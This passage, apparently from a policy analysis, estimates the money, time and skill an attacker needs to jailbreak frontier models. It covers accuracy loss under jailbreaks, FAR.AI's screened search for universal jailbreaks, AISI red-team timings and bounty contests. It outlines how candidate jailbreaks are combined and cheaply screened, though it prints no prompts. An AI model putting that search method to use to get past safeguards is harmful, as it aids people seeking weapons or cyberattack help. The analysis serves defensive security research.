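Across eight attacks, tested mainly on versions of Llama 3.1, the loss of accuracy, or jailbreak tax, ranged from almost nothing to 92 per cent. The tax had no clear relation to how often an attack got past the model's refusals. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks drew answers to more than 99 per cent of the questions, but accuracy fell by as much as 26 per cent. The tax did not consistently rise with harder problems, and it did not fall with larger models. The 405-billion-parameter Llama lost about as much accuracy as the versions with 8 and 70 billion.

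A high tax can matter far more than the price of queries. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally answered 93.9 per cent of the school mathematics problems correctly. The attack that reduced accuracy most cut that by 91 per cent, to about one correct answer in 12. An attacker using that method would have to buy about 12 answers, on average, to get a correct one, and would still have to work out which one was correct.

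More recent evidence suggests that defenders can't rely on this tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had been attacking real safeguards. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, while the strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7 per cent when set to think for as long as possible.

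| Accuracy without a jailbreak → average with one | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge related to weapons (WMDP) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Practical virology (VCT, text only) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
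| Planning DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request, and the weaker models often misread it, so they made mistakes before they got to the biology. Stronger models understood the disguised requests and answered about as well as usual. Their accuracy still fell more on reasoning questions than on recall questions, though Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because they had only five sets of questions. The jailbreak that was best at evading Anthropic's filters reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2 per cent, and variants of it that evaded the filters more successfully made the answers no worse.

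The two studies disagree about whether the tax is lower for more capable models, perhaps partly because they used different attacks. The worst losses in the earlier study came from attacks in which a helper model rewrites the request. If the rewrite drops or changes a detail, even a very capable target cannot recover it. Zhu and colleagues used fixed transformations, from which a capable enough model can recover the original question. Attackers can choose their method, so the lowest available tax matters more than the average, and even in the earlier study the lowest was close to zero.

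Zhu and colleagues' results cover only one company's models and harmless questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past the company's filters. Jailbreaks may also impair a model more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked through 30 open-ended biology tasks, searching the web and delegating work to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks cut its score by an average of 40 per cent, compared with 8 to 15 per cent for the same model on single questions. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks to this setting themselves, and a more skilled attacker's versions might lower the score less.

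The size of the tax matters less to an attacker than whether the jailbroken model still outperforms the alternatives. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker whose best alternative was a model at Sonnet 4.5's level would therefore have gained from jailbreaking Opus 4.6, but would have done better to use the alternative than to jailbreak Haiku 4.5.

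### What checking adds

If an apparent success costs *s*, checking it costs *k*, and a share *a* of the answers is correct, then a correct answer costs (*s* + *k*)/*a* on average. When each answer costs 40 cents and half are correct, a correct answer costs 80 cents plus the cost of two checks. The total is $7.47 if each check takes ten minutes at $20 an hour, as calculated earlier, and $300.80 if an expert charges $150 per check. If the only way to check an answer is to follow the instructions using $200 worth of materials, the total is $400.80, and each failed trial may also take weeks.

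The formula assumes that the check catches every error, which a novice's check won't. In one of Nikolić and colleagues' examples, a jailbroken model showed detailed working but arrived at 7 kilograms instead of the correct 20. A reader who can't do the sum has no reason to doubt it. Suppose a novice accepts every correct answer but also accepts 40 per cent of the wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, 71 per cent of the accepted answers will be correct. The chance that ten accepted answers are all correct is then about 3.5 per cent. For a novice who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, it is about 0.1 per cent.

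Novices have some cheap substitutes for expertise. They can ask the same question five times and keep the most common answer. At 40 cents per answer, this costs $2, less than ten minutes of their own time is worth. It helps if the model's mistakes are scattered, but not if it makes the same mistake each time. They can also ask a second model to review the answer. Nikolić and colleagues doubt whether models have enough knowledge to judge harmful answers reliably even in research, and a novice couldn't tell when the second model was wrong.

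Once checking costs more than querying, accuracy affects the cost of a usable answer more than API prices do. Doubling the cost of an apparent success from 40 to 80 cents raises the total from $7.47 to $8.27, while halving the accuracy to 25 per cent raises it to $14.93. The decline in the jailbreak tax therefore helps the attacker. A correct answer to one of the graduate-level science questions would cost $9.55 from jailbroken Haiku 4.5 and $4.28 from jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, if both models cost 40 cents an answer and $3.33 a check.

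More accurate models also make it reasonable to skip the check more often. A check that costs $3.33 and catches every error is worth making only if the expected loss from acting on an unchecked answer is higher than that. If half the answers are wrong, checking is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than $6.67, but if 5 per cent are wrong, the threshold rises to $66.60. A fraudster sending emails could skip the check at either level of accuracy, but someone building a weapon would still need to check nearly everything.

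## What does it cost to find a reusable jailbreak?

An attacker without a working method first has to pay to find one. This discovery cost is *F* in the break-even condition. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated it in July 2026 for their AI Security Leaderboard by searching for universal jailbreaks on four flagship models and converting the results into dollars.

### How FAR.AI ran the search

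The researchers began with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine in more than 100 million valid ways, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red-teamer choose another 500. Each combination, or candidate, is a fixed method that can be applied to any harmful request.

The four models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers reached them through the ordinary API. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests state a harmful aim openly. The other half ask for technical details that have little use except to cause harm.

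Repeating a request without a jailbreak almost never worked. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests to each model ten times, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one request, and Claude Fable 5 did so for none.

The candidates then went through three rounds. The researchers scored each domain separately, so a candidate could advance for explosives but be eliminated for chemical weapons.

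| Round | Requests per domain | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The first round took at least 60,000 queries per model. Running every candidate on every request would have taken 540,000.

A small language model judged whether each reply gave real help, addressed the request, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. A reply counted as a success only if it met all three criteria.

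### The cost formula

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who has the same candidates and wants one universal jailbreak in one domain. The attacker takes candidates in random order and stops at the first that passes a final test. The expected cost is

*c* × [8 + *s* × 95] × *n* × *d*

Here *c* is the average price of an attempt, the bracketed term is the average number of attempts per candidate, *n* is the number of candidates the attacker tries per success, and *d* corrects for candidates that closely resemble each other.

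The bracket describes a short screen followed by a longer test. The attacker first tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than 4 succeed. A share *s* of candidates survives, and the attacker tries each of these on 95 more requests, for a total of 103. A candidate passes if it succeeds on at least 75 per cent of the 103, or 78 requests.

The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of how many trials it takes to tell a jailbreak that works 85 per cent of the time from one that works 75 per cent of the time. With a 5 per cent chance of accepting the weaker one and a 20 per cent chance of rejecting the stronger one, the sample size is

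[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

which rounds up to 103. (The pass mark of 78 is more lenient than this calculation implies, because a jailbreak that works exactly 75 per cent of the time would reach it in nearly half of all tests.)

Eight requests are enough to sort candidates roughly. A candidate with a 75 per cent success rate fails the screen less than 3 per cent of the time. One with a 20 per cent success rate passes about 6 per cent of the time, and the confirmation then rejects it.

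The formula divides the number of candidates by the number of successes to get *n*, and it counts doubtful successes only in part. A candidate that worked on 90 per cent of requests counts as almost a full success, and one that worked on exactly 75 per cent counts as a little over a third of one.

Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one technique expose a model less than ten different techniques do, so the correction *d* depends on how many techniques the successful candidates share. The overlap between two candidates is the number of techniques they have in common divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any that every candidate uses. If *k* candidates work equally well and each pair has an overlap of *r*, the correction is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, which equals 1 when the candidates have no overlap.

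As an invented example, suppose that 5 of 1,000 candidates work, so *n* is 200, and that each pair overlaps by one eighth, so *d* is 1.5. If an attempt costs 2 cents and 5 per cent of candidates pass the screen, the expected cost is

$0.02 × [8 + 0.05 × 95] × 200 × 1.5 ≈ $77

An attacker who skipped the screen would use 103 attempts on every candidate. With the other factors unchanged, this would cost about $618, eight times as much as with the screen.

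Both sums are averages. To be 95 per cent sure of finding a jailbreak, the attacker has to budget for about 600 candidates, or $230 with the screen.

Screening yields a similar saving in FAR.AI's own estimates, cutting the cost by a factor of about 5 to 11. Very little screening is needed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median cost across the five domains falls from $3,300 with no screen to $323 with a single request per candidate. It reaches a minimum of $285 at three requests and rises to $393 at eight, the number Timm and colleagues use for their main results. An attacker who screened with fewer requests would therefore pay somewhat less than the published prices.

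Raising the threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal" from 60 to 90 per cent lowers the formula's estimated cost, although it should raise it, since fewer candidates qualify. Much of the drop comes from the confirmation test, which by the calculation above needs 142 requests at a 60 per cent threshold and only 25 at 90 per cent. The ranking of the models stays the same at every threshold in this range, so the formula is more reliable for comparing models than for estimating the cost of a jailbreak that meets a particular threshold.

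### What the search found

The random candidates included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting any that passed in at least one domain. The average cost was about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. None of the random or expert candidates was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

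The formula gives higher prices for an attacker looking for a first universal jailbreak in a particular domain.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
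| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in every domain.

None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology, including the two that had one in every other domain. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that drew harmful information "across every domain we tested". That claim can't refer to universal jailbreaks, because no candidate reached 75 per cent on Grok in biology.

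One likely reason is that the weaker providers filter biology requests most heavily. When the researchers sent their requests to Gemini without a jailbreak, Google's system blocked 97 to 100 per cent of the biology requests before the model could reply, but at most 3 per cent in any other domain. Grok's system blocked more than 80 per cent of biology requests and none of the explosives or cyber requests. Blocking before the reply can't fully explain a model's resistance to jailbreaks, though, because OpenAI's system blocked fewer than 3 per cent of chemical requests at that stage, and GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreak in the chemical domain.

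Errors by the automated judge may also have hidden some biology jailbreaks. The FAR.AI team labelled 600 replies by hand and found that the judge missed 23.6 per cent of real successes overall and a third of those in biology, but counted only 2.3 per cent of failures as successes. If the biology misses were spread evenly across replies, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent and fail the 75 per cent test.

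The misses can't have been that even, because ten expert-built candidates passed in biology on Grok 4.3, the previous version. Still, a few candidates that scored just under 75 per cent may have had a true score above it. The same error affects the other domains, so Grok and Gemini probably have more universal jailbreaks than the published count, and the cost of finding one is probably correspondingly lower.

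The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 shows that a provider can eliminate the jailbreaks found in one domain without reducing the number in others. Grok 4.5 had none of Grok 4.3's ten biology jailbreaks, but it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four domains.

### Why there are two prices

The $58 and $278 figures are the researchers' spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. The table's figures are estimates of what an attacker would spend to find the first one. If candidates are drawn at random, the two kinds of figure should be nearly the same. If 63 of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker tries about 16 on average to find one, and 16 candidates cost about as much as FAR.AI's spending divided by 63.

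The figures differ partly because the lower ones accept a jailbreak in any domain, while the higher ones require a particular domain, test each survivor on 103 requests, and discount doubtful successes. The correction for near-duplicates can add much more to the difference. If all 1,000 candidates worked and each pair overlapped by one eighth, the attacker would succeed with the first candidate, so *n* would be 1. But *d* would be 1 + 999/8, or about 126, so the formula would include the cost of 126 candidates.

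An attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's list needs the same number of draws whether or not the successful candidates resemble each other, so the correction overstates that attacker's cost, especially on a model with many successes. The correction makes more sense for an attacker who has to build their own list, because if every success depends on one technique that the list omits, the search will fail however long it runs.

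Which domain looks weakest for Grok depends on the figure used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average cost of $24 in the cyber domain, the lowest of any domain. The first-jailbreak estimate for cyber is $206, the highest of the four domains in which the search succeeded. That would happen if Grok had many cyber jailbreaks that were similar to each other, or many that only just passed.

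Gemini's average cost is also uncertain because only 18 of the 1,000 candidates succeeded. The statistical margin of error runs from about 11 to 28 successes, which would put the average between about $180 and $440. This hardly matters for the break-even condition, because every finite estimate that uses the screen is below $600, and a novice with $30,000 could pay that more than 50 times.

### What the $14,200 bound means

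When no candidate works, calculating *n* would mean dividing by zero, so Timm and colleagues calculate a lower bound instead. If a share *r* of all possible candidates worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail would be (1 − *r*)^1,000, which is 5 per cent when *r* is about 0.3 per cent. So after 1,000 failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 candidate in 333 works, and that a random search would have to try at least 333 on average to find one that does. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on *r* is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

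The bound describes the cost of a search of this kind if there is anything to find. It doesn't guarantee that an attacker will spend that much. A lucky attacker could succeed on the first try, and the calculation doesn't cover attackers who use a different method. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, a recent universal jailbreak got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be true, since that jailbreak may have used techniques outside FAR.AI's 67 or a search that adapted to the model's replies.

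The dollar amount is also less precise than it looks. Timm and colleagues give $14,200 for every combination of model and domain without a success, although their formula multiplies by price and the providers charge different prices. They also give the same amount with and without the screen. If almost every candidate fails the screen, an attacker who uses it makes little more than 8 attempts per candidate instead of 103, so the formula should give a bound up to 13 times lower. If $14,200 is right for an attacker who tests every candidate in full, the bound for one who screens first could be as low as about $1,100.

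This weakens the claim that costs differ between models "over a hundredfold". Dividing $14,200 by $58 gives 245, but the two numbers measure different things. If we use first-jailbreak estimates for every model, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is at least 139-fold for chemical weapons and 69-fold for cyberattacks. If the correct lower bound is $1,100, the minimum gap for cyberattacks falls to about fivefold. The success counts are stronger evidence that the models differ, because the same 1,000 random candidates produced 63 successes on one model and none on another.

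Even if the $14,200 lower bound is correct, it is less than half of a novice's $30,000 budget. The real cost may be far higher, or the jailbreak may not exist, but this result alone doesn't show that a novice couldn't afford to jailbreak the two strongest models.

### How much expertise helped

The red-teamer's 500 candidates produced many more universal jailbreaks than the 1,000 random ones.

| Universal in at least one domain | Random (of 1,000) | Expert-built (of 500) |
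|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expertise raised the success rate per candidate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. The expert-built jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains much more often than the random ones, which tended to work in only one. A specialist targeting one model could probably do better, because the red-teamer had not tailored the candidates to any model and had spread them evenly over the main types of attack instead of concentrating on the best.

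The expert red-teamer did better mostly by leaving out techniques that didn't help. They kept returning to a small set that each raised the success rate, while the random candidates included many that had no effect or lowered it. The ten combinations of domain and weaker model ranked in nearly the same order of success under both kinds of search, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). Timm and colleagues conclude that the red-teamer exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than uncovering different ones.

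With a 77 per cent success rate, an attacker needs 1.3 candidates on average. Testing each on all 103 requests, at 2 cents a request, costs about $2.70 in total, compared with $51 in the invented example before the correction for near-duplicates.

Expertise, though, can save an attacker no more money than the random search would have cost. Against Gemini, that is about $278, or less than three hours of work at $100 an hour. Someone who lacks the skill can buy more queries instead. Neither approach worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the experiment gives no estimate of what expertise is worth where a search is most expensive.

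### What the price leaves out

The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. But the researchers rewrote most of the techniques before using them, because providers patch prompts that circulate widely. They also wrote software to combine the techniques, prepared hundreds of test requests, and built and checked the automated judge.

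An attacker could make do with less, perhaps 50 requests in one domain and a rougher judge. If this still took two weeks, or 80 hours at $100 an hour, the labour would cost $8,000, about 29 times the average cost of finding a jailbreak for Gemini and 138 times the cost for Grok. Timm and colleagues accept that, for attackers without the tools, their figures are useful for comparing models but do not give an actual price. If someone published a similar toolkit, most of this labour would be unnecessary and the figures would be much more realistic.

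The formula also leaves out the attacker's time during the search, which is what Davies and his team measured, and any accounts that a provider closes. The attacker in the invented example sends about 2,550 harmful requests before finding a jailbreak, and the price is $77 only if no ban interrupts the search.

For the stronger models, the most important attacks FAR.AI left out are adaptive ones, in which the attacker reads each reply and adjusts the next attempt. FAR.AI tested only fixed candidate jailbreaks. Some included follow-up messages, but these stayed the same whatever the model replied. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says the organization deliberately did not make the test as hard as possible.

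Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each needs its own long search against the live model, and repeating that search for so many candidates and requests would have been too expensive. They add that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. An attacker has to run only one search, so a method too expensive for a survey of four models may be affordable for someone targeting one. The prices for Grok and Gemini are therefore more informative than the $14,200 bound for Claude and GPT. A cheaper adaptive method could only lower the Grok and Gemini prices, which are already small, but it could make the bound irrelevant.

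Finally, an attacker who pays this price gets answers that look useful but may not be correct. Red-teamers without expertise in the five domains labelled the 600 replies by checking whether each was specific enough for an expert to assess. Nobody then assessed whether the replies were correct.

### Newer models

The published prices are for models whose developers have since released newer ones. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. That suggests a reusable jailbreak costs more to find on Astra, but doesn't establish how much more.

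Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers more recent releases. It measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the chance for GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4 per cent on chemical weapons. The chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 5.7 per cent on chemical weapons and 6.2 per cent on biological weapons.

These rates are not enough to calculate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. A rate of 5.7 per cent could mean that about 1 attack in 18 works on every request and the others never work. An attacker using the screening method above would then find a universal jailbreak quickly. But it could also mean that every attack works on 5.7 per cent of requests, in which case none of them would be universal.

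## How much time and skill does it take?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the working hours that FAR.AI's prices leave out. Its experts pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI defines this as a jailbreak that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden requests about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would.

### How long the experts take

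AISI reports in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In the report's best-known comparison, which concerns biological misuse, finding a jailbreak took about 10 minutes for one model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in effort, but the two times measure different work, because the expert looked up and applied a publicly known attack on the older model but had to develop a new jailbreak for the newer one. Without a published attack, the older model might also have taken hours, and anyone given the new jailbreak could presumably have used it on the newer model within minutes.

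| Target | Harm | Expert time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model of the pair | Biological | About 10 minutes | Universal, using a public attack |
| Newer model of the pair | Biological | Over 7 hours | Universal, using a new attack |
| One model, two kinds of harm | Biological / other | About 5 hours / 10 minutes | Jailbroken on both |
| Recent models from several providers (2025) | Biological | About 30 minutes to 5 hours | Universal |
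| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Cyber | 6 hours | Universal, including multi-step tasks |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Cyber | A few hours, then two more days | Single answers, then some multi-step actions |

AISI attributes the differences between models mainly to how much each company has invested in defences, not to how capable its model is. In a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

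The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI, which reports that AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version it received was misconfigured. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the system before those changes, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a time for the changed one.

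Davies, who leads AISI's red team, calls time "a pretty rough metric". One difficulty is that his team, he says, develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. Safeguards may therefore have improved between the newer model in the 2025 comparison and GPT-5.5, even though the times were similar, because a better-equipped team may have needed six hours for a job that would once have taken it much longer.

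### What the attack on Claude Fable 5 achieved

AISI tested the launch version of Claude Fable 5 and reported its results on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that Davies wrote that the team had a jailbreak "within a few hours of access". The jailbreak worked on single questions, each with one reply. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* adds that the questions were about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

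Over two more days, the team extended the jailbreak so that the model would sometimes use software tools to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they did not get it to complete a long one. Davies described the work as substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

How much this would help an attacker depends on their skill. A skilled hacker may need only an answer to one hard question, while a novice would benefit far more from a model that carries out the whole attack. AISI did not get a model to do that.

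AISI warned against using the times to measure the strength of Fable 5's safeguards, because it had little time for testing and had to adapt its methods to long tasks in which the model acts on its own. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, nonetheless compares the six hours for GPT-5.5 with the hours and then days for Fable 5. Six hours on GPT-5.5 produced a universal jailbreak that also worked on multi-step tasks, while more than two days on Fable 5 produced something narrower, so the comparison favours Fable 5 if it means anything.

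SC Media reports that Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tested an early version of Fable 5's safeguards on a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It took the company five days to make the model exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. Another company, 10a Labs, spent 20 hours trying to produce ransomware with the same model and failed.

The newest figures are for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests while trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities. The testers found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They got a working exploit in four sessions, but only after a second, less capable model supplied critical parts.

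Anthropic does not count those four sessions as breaches, because Fable 5.1 answered only requests that the company's policy allows. Anthropic also expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable's help, though it reports no test of that. But an attacker cares only whether the exploit works, and Trajectory Labs spent about 18 hours per working exploit, on publicly known vulnerabilities.

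### What expert hours mean for a novice

AISI expects a novice would take "far longer" than its experts to develop a jailbreak like the one that took them seven hours, but doesn't estimate how much longer. If a novice took 20 times as long, the search would last 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. At 100 times as long, it would last 700 hours, or more than four months. A patient person could manage either, but a longer search gives the provider more time to close accounts and patch weaknesses.

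Experts are faster partly because they already have methods that have worked before. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) describes how 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, tried its existing catalogue of jailbreaks on Fable 5 at launch. Eleven worked on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Testing stopped when Anthropic suspended the model, so more may have worked. The count is 0DIN's own, and a jailbreak doesn't have to be universal to be on the list.

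Public methods did worse. An outside tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the single-message requests for help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits or evading detection. The two tests may have used different requests and different definitions of success, but together they suggest that a private collection of methods was more useful against this model than publicly available ones.

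FAR.AI's expert had a similar advantage over random search on the weaker models but none on the two strongest, so knowing existing jailbreak techniques helps only while some of them still work.

A novice can use jailbreaks that other people find, because the public is large and some of its members publish their findings. If 1,000 hobbyists each had an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a jailbreak this month, the chance that at least one would succeed would be above 99.99 per cent. If that person published the jailbreak, everyone who read about it could skip the search. However, hobbyists' chances aren't really independent. If they all try variations on the same public techniques, a defence that stops those techniques will stop nearly all the hobbyists.

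Novices also have to work out which public claims are true. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a researcher announced a jailbreak and shared examples. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and a novice relying on the post would have had no easy way to tell who was right.

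A novice with $30,000 can hire a willing expert for 300 hours at $100 an hour, which is more than 40 times as long as AISI needed to jailbreak the newer model in its comparison. Even at $500 an hour, the money buys 60 hours. It is harder to find a competent person who will knowingly help with a weapon, or who can be kept from realising what the work is for.

### The Constitutional Classifiers contests

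Contests show what larger groups can do. The best-documented ones tested Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic trains on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first contest, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over about two months attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype filters. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions.

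Nobody found one, though participants did get answers to some of the questions. The prototype refused many harmless requests and was expensive to run, which made it unsuitable for ordinary customers. The contest therefore showed that very strict filters could withstand 3,000 hours of attack, but it did not show that a usable product could.

Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

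The 3,700 hours are the combined effort of everyone who took part, including those who failed, so a winner may have needed only a small fraction of that time. The public contest ended differently from the private one after a similar number of hours, but the contestants alone can't explain the difference, because the filters, questions and rules had also changed.

The $55,000 in prize money works out to about $15 an hour for 3,700 hours of work, and most participants got nothing. At $100 an hour, the same work would have cost $370,000. People evidently took part for other reasons too, such as enjoyment and reputation, so the payout is a poor guide to what it would cost to hire them.

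### Bounties in 2025 and 2026

Companies have since offered larger rewards. In May 2025, Anthropic opened a bounty of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated filters. OpenAI offered $25,000 that summer to the first person to make ChatGPT Agent answer ten biological and chemical questions with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several jailbreaks. OpenAI repeated the offer for GPT-5. Entrants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't learn much from the lack of a public winner.

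| Test of Anthropic's safeguards | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Private contest (results January 2025) | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | None |
| Public demonstration (February 2025) | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One |
| Newer filters (January 2026) | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | None |
| Fable 5, public bounty (June 2026) | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | None |
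| Fable 5, private bounty (June 2026) | 2,000 submissions | None |

CNAS gives the January 2026 figures and notes that testers still found narrower jailbreaks. Participants in the public bounty on Fable 5 found two such jailbreaks, each for a specific task that Anthropic described as simpler and more likely to have legitimate uses. In July, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a bounty platform.

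The average attempt lasted 36 seconds in the public bounty on Fable 5 (1,000 hours over 100,000 attempts) and 31 seconds in the January test. One specialist working for a week differs from many people making thousands of brief attempts, because the specialist can build each attempt on the last and write tools along the way. That may be why AISI got further with Fable 5 in a few days than the public did in 1,000 hours, although AISI and the bounty also used different tasks.

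Contests with an easier goal produce many more successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, in which people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 settings. Participants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 60,000 times. The prize pool was $171,800, or less than $3 per success. That figure isn't the price of a forbidden answer, because breaking one rule is a far smaller achievement than finding a universal jailbreak, and most of the attacks worked through material that the agents read while doing a task.

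### What a reward reveals

The economics of such rewards go back to *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002), which proposed measuring a system's strength by its cost to break, meaning the least anyone would have to spend to find a new way in. A company can't observe that cost directly, but it can estimate it by offering a reward. If someone claims a $20,000 reward, breaking the system cost that person no more than $20,000, assuming they did it for the money. If no one claims it, that suggests the cost is higher. By raising the offer until someone accepts, the company can estimate both a lower and an upper limit on the cost.

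By this reasoning, a universal jailbreak of the system in the public demonstration cost at least one person no more than $20,000 in February 2025. That is within a novice's budget, but the novice would have had to find that person. The cost could also have been higher, because someone who enjoys the work or wants recognition may put in $30,000 worth of time for a $20,000 prize.

An unclaimed reward is much weaker evidence, because people may have reasons not to claim it that have nothing to do with the system's strength. Suppose finding the jailbreak costs *c*, the entrant succeeds with chance *q*, and entering carries an expected legal or personal cost of *L*. Someone interested only in money will enter if

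*q* · *R* > *c* + *L*

where *R* is the reward. A researcher who fears prosecution, or who would lose a job by breaking an employer's rules, has a high *L*. Bounties usually promise not to pursue people who follow the rules, but that promise doesn't bind a foreign government or an employer. A criminal also faces legal risk, but has already accepted it.

A bounty's rules may exclude attacks that would work. If a bounty pays only for a single method that answers ten out of ten questions, it pays nothing for one that answers nine. Under FAR.AI's 75 per cent threshold, that method would count as universal, and it would be useful to many attackers. Invitation-only bounties also miss attacks by people who weren't invited, and a one-week bounty misses attacks that take longer to develop.

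Someone who finds a jailbreak may also leave the reward unclaimed if another buyer offers more than *R* or if the same method could win a bigger prize in a later contest.

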